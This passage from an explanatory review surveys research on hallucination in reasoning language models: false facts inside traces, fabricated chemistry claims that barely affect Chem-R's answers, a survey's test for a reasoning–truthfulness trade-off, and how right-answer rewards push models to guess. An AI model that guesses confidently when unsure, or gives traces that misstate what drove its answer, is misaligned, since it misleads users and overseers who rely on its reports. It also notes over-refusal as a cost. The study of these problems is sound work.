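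More effort seems to have reduced hallucination, but this could be a selection effect, because the rates exclude the many medium-effort traces that ran out of space before reaching an answer. If every unfinished response about a term's meaning had become a hallucination, the medium-effort rate would be about 53%, still slightly below the 55% at low effort. For the place of discovery, the same assumption gives 86%, well above the low-effort rate. The experiment is therefore no evidence that more reasoning made this model worse, and only limited evidence that it helped.

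### Facts that go wrong inside a trace

A model may misstate a fact partway through a trace even though it answers correctly when asked about that fact alone. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in the wrong answers of two small Qwen3 models, one of them a reasoning model. They used a larger model to find the faulty step in each trace and, if that step contained a false factual claim, to turn the claim into a separate question. They then gave the small model that question without the trace.

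In nearly 70% of the cases where the small model hallucinated, it got the fact right when asked separately. The researchers conclude that the surrounding text caused the error. This is some of the best evidence for the comparison with detailed human scenarios, because what the model had already written seems to have made a false detail more likely.

The 70% figure is a share of the errors behind wrong answers, not of all the facts in a trace. Hu and colleagues did not examine traces with right answers, so they can't show how often a model writes a false fact and then corrects it or never uses it. The separate question may also have been clearer than the original step. The study does not compare long traces with short ones, and a misleading sentence could cause an error in a short trace too.

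Because the model can usually state the fact correctly, comparing its attempts at the same problem can help expose the error. Hu and colleagues trained models to favor steps consistent with their other attempts, and the models' scores on mathematics and factual tests improved modestly. Such training can't correct a false claim that the model repeats in every attempt.

Checking every claim in a trace takes a lot of work in most subjects. In chemistry, a program can do some of this checking, because it can tell whether a molecule contains a particular group of atoms. In *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) counted a claim about such a group as fabricated if the group did not appear in the question, the model's answer or the reference answer, where there was one.

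They followed the fabrication rate through the training of a chemistry model named Chem-R.

| Stage of training | Fabricated claims |
|---|---|
| Original general model | 34.7% |
| After training on worked chemistry examples | 22.1% |
| After reinforcement learning for right answers | 22.6% |
| After further training with a reward that also checked the claims | 4.3% |

In the last stage of training, the model earned the reward for a right answer only if its trace contained no fabricated claims. Fabrication fell by about four-fifths, while trace length and answer accuracy stayed about the same. Longer traces generally contained more fabrication across the models in the study, but this result shows that they don't have to contain as much. Because the reward and the evaluation used the same kind of check, other false statements may not have declined as much.

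The study also shows that a false claim in a trace can have little effect on the answer. When Chem-R had to identify a molecule from a description, 41% of its answers were exactly right, and about 31% of those right answers followed a trace with at least one fabrication. The traces for right and wrong answers contained almost the same amount of fabrication.

Li and colleagues then took responses with correct answers and changed the name of a group of atoms in either the trace or the question. In a paired comparison of 669 responses, changing the trace made 5.1% of the answers wrong, while changing the question made 41.3% wrong. The model apparently relied on the question and made little use of its own statements about these groups.

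The model did use other parts of the trace. Replacing the whole trace with one from another problem changed about 30% of the right answers, and damaging the model's rough drafts of the molecule also made its answers worse. A person who reads the trace as an explanation may therefore believe a false claim that had almost no effect on the answer.

### Comparing reasoning with everything else held fixed

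*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of 312 papers and company reports, points out that developers who train a reasoning model usually change its data, rewards and training methods together. Any of these changes could make the model hallucinate more or less than an ordinary one, so it is a mistake to attribute any difference to reasoning, as many studies do.

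One study in the survey compared 12 pairs of models. In all four pairs where developers used worked examples followed by reinforcement learning, the reasoning model did better on both sets of factual questions. In all three pairs where they used only reinforcement learning, the reasoning model did worse on TriviaQA. Both groups of reasoning models were trained to reason, so the results suggest that the training method matters. They don't show which part of the method matters, because the pairs differed in several ways.

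Another study found more hallucinations in long answers from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B than in those from ordinary models. But the models also differed in how much detail they gave, so a higher count of hallucinations may not mean a higher rate per claim.

Yu and colleagues propose a stricter test. Researchers change one thing, such as the reasoning budget, and measure the resulting change in reasoning ability, ΔR, and in factual reliability, ΔF. Before the experiment, they choose the smallest gain and the smallest loss that would matter, written δR and δF. The change has improved reasoning at the expense of facts if

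ΔR > δR and ΔF < −δF

The evidence must also be precise enough to rule out changes smaller than the margins. Suppose both margins are two percentage points, and a larger budget raises accuracy on mathematics by 10 points and lowers accuracy on factual questions by 5. If the confidence interval for the factual loss runs from 1 point to 9, the experiment has not met the standard, because the true loss could be below the two-point margin.

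Yu and colleagues checked 58 sources against this test, 34 from their collection and 24 from further searches. None passed, even without the requirements for set margins and reported uncertainty. Most of the studies had a different purpose. Some changed several things at once, some did not measure reasoning ability separately, and others reported false facts in traces but did not insert them to test their effect.

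The finding weakens the claim that researchers have shown a trade-off between reasoning and truthfulness. It does not show that reasoning is harmless, because an experiment that didn't measure both could not have detected a trade-off. The test also requires an improvement in reasoning, so a change that made a model less truthful without improving its reasoning would not count. Yu and colleagues therefore describe the question as open. They may also have missed a relevant study, because they selected their 312 sources and did not try to cover the whole literature.

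### Why rewards for right answers encourage guessing

The reward used in training could make reasoning models hallucinate more even if reasoning itself does not. If a right answer earns 1 and either a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than declining to answer.

The method DeepSeek used to train R1 favours attempts that score above their group's average. Suppose a model doesn't know the answer to a factual question and makes 16 attempts. It guesses right once by luck, guesses wrong 12 times, and declines to answer three times. The table shows the training scores under two rewards.

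| Attempt | Score if right earns 1 and everything else earns 0 | Score if right earns 1, declining 0 and wrong −1 |
|---|---|---|
| The right guess | +3.87 | +2.89 |
| Each wrong guess | −0.26 | −0.54 |
| Each refusal | −0.26 | +1.18 |
| Average of all 13 guesses | +0.06 | −0.27 |

Under the first reward, the training favours guessing over declining. The second reverses this by making wrong answers costly. If a wrong answer costs k and declining earns nothing, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected reward of

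p − k × (1 − p)

This is positive only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). A model should therefore answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right if k is 1, or more than 75% likely if k is 3. The penalty does not encourage a model to decline if declining is penalized as much as a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues gave right answers +1 and all other responses −1 in their training against hallucination, so the model still had nothing to gain by declining.

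A large penalty can lead a model to avoid false claims by refusing to say anything useful. Jung and Gonen found that the models that most often declined questions about invented things also tended to decline more questions about real, common things.

This incentive to guess does not depend on the length of a trace. But reasoning models get a great deal of training with rewards for right answers, so comparing them with ordinary models could make an effect of the reward look like an effect of reasoning. The reward could also affect how a model uses a long trace. If declining to answer gets no reward, the model has an incentive to keep searching for a plausible answer and none to decline.

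Yu and colleagues think that several compatible findings support the idea that rewards favour answering, but that no decisive experiment has yet confirmed it. They propose training copies of one model with different rewards while keeping the data, reasoning budget and evaluation the same. Researchers would then count false answers, useful answers and unnecessary refusals on the same questions, so a model could not look more truthful merely by answering less.
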